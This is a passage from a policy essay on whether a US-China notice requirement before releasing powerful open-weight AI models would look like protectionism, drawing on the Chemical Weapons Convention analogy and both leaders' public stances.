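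The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries a reason to join by barring members from sending Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. The United States and China could similarly allow private transfers of covered weights only to countries that require notice and ban onward transfer. This would not work for open releases.

### Would notice protect the leaders?

Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted notice in order to protect its lead. American companies could use a Chinese developer's notice period to cut prices or launch their own models sooner, and the US government could press the developer to delay. Hedlin warns that if the United States proposed safety rules for open-weight models when no American open-weight model was capable enough to be covered, the proposal could look like a pretext for holding back China's AI industry.

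Trump's and Xi's public positions make agreement harder. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has promoted open-source AI as a benefit to developing countries (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). A notice duty that mainly delayed open releases would therefore target something China wants to offer the world.

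China also has some leverage. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets China's proposed export controls as a signal that it could cut off the open models on which many foreign start-ups depend. But if China withheld open models, it would lose users and influence in friendly countries too, because a developer cannot publish weights for everyone except Americans.

The suspicion that notice protects the leaders is hardest to answer if the notice period is long or the rule covers only open releases. Both governments could reduce this suspicion by shortening the period, applying the same capability test to hosted and open models, and not sharing release dates with their own companies. Z.ai's two-week wait with GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese developer finds that much notice acceptable.
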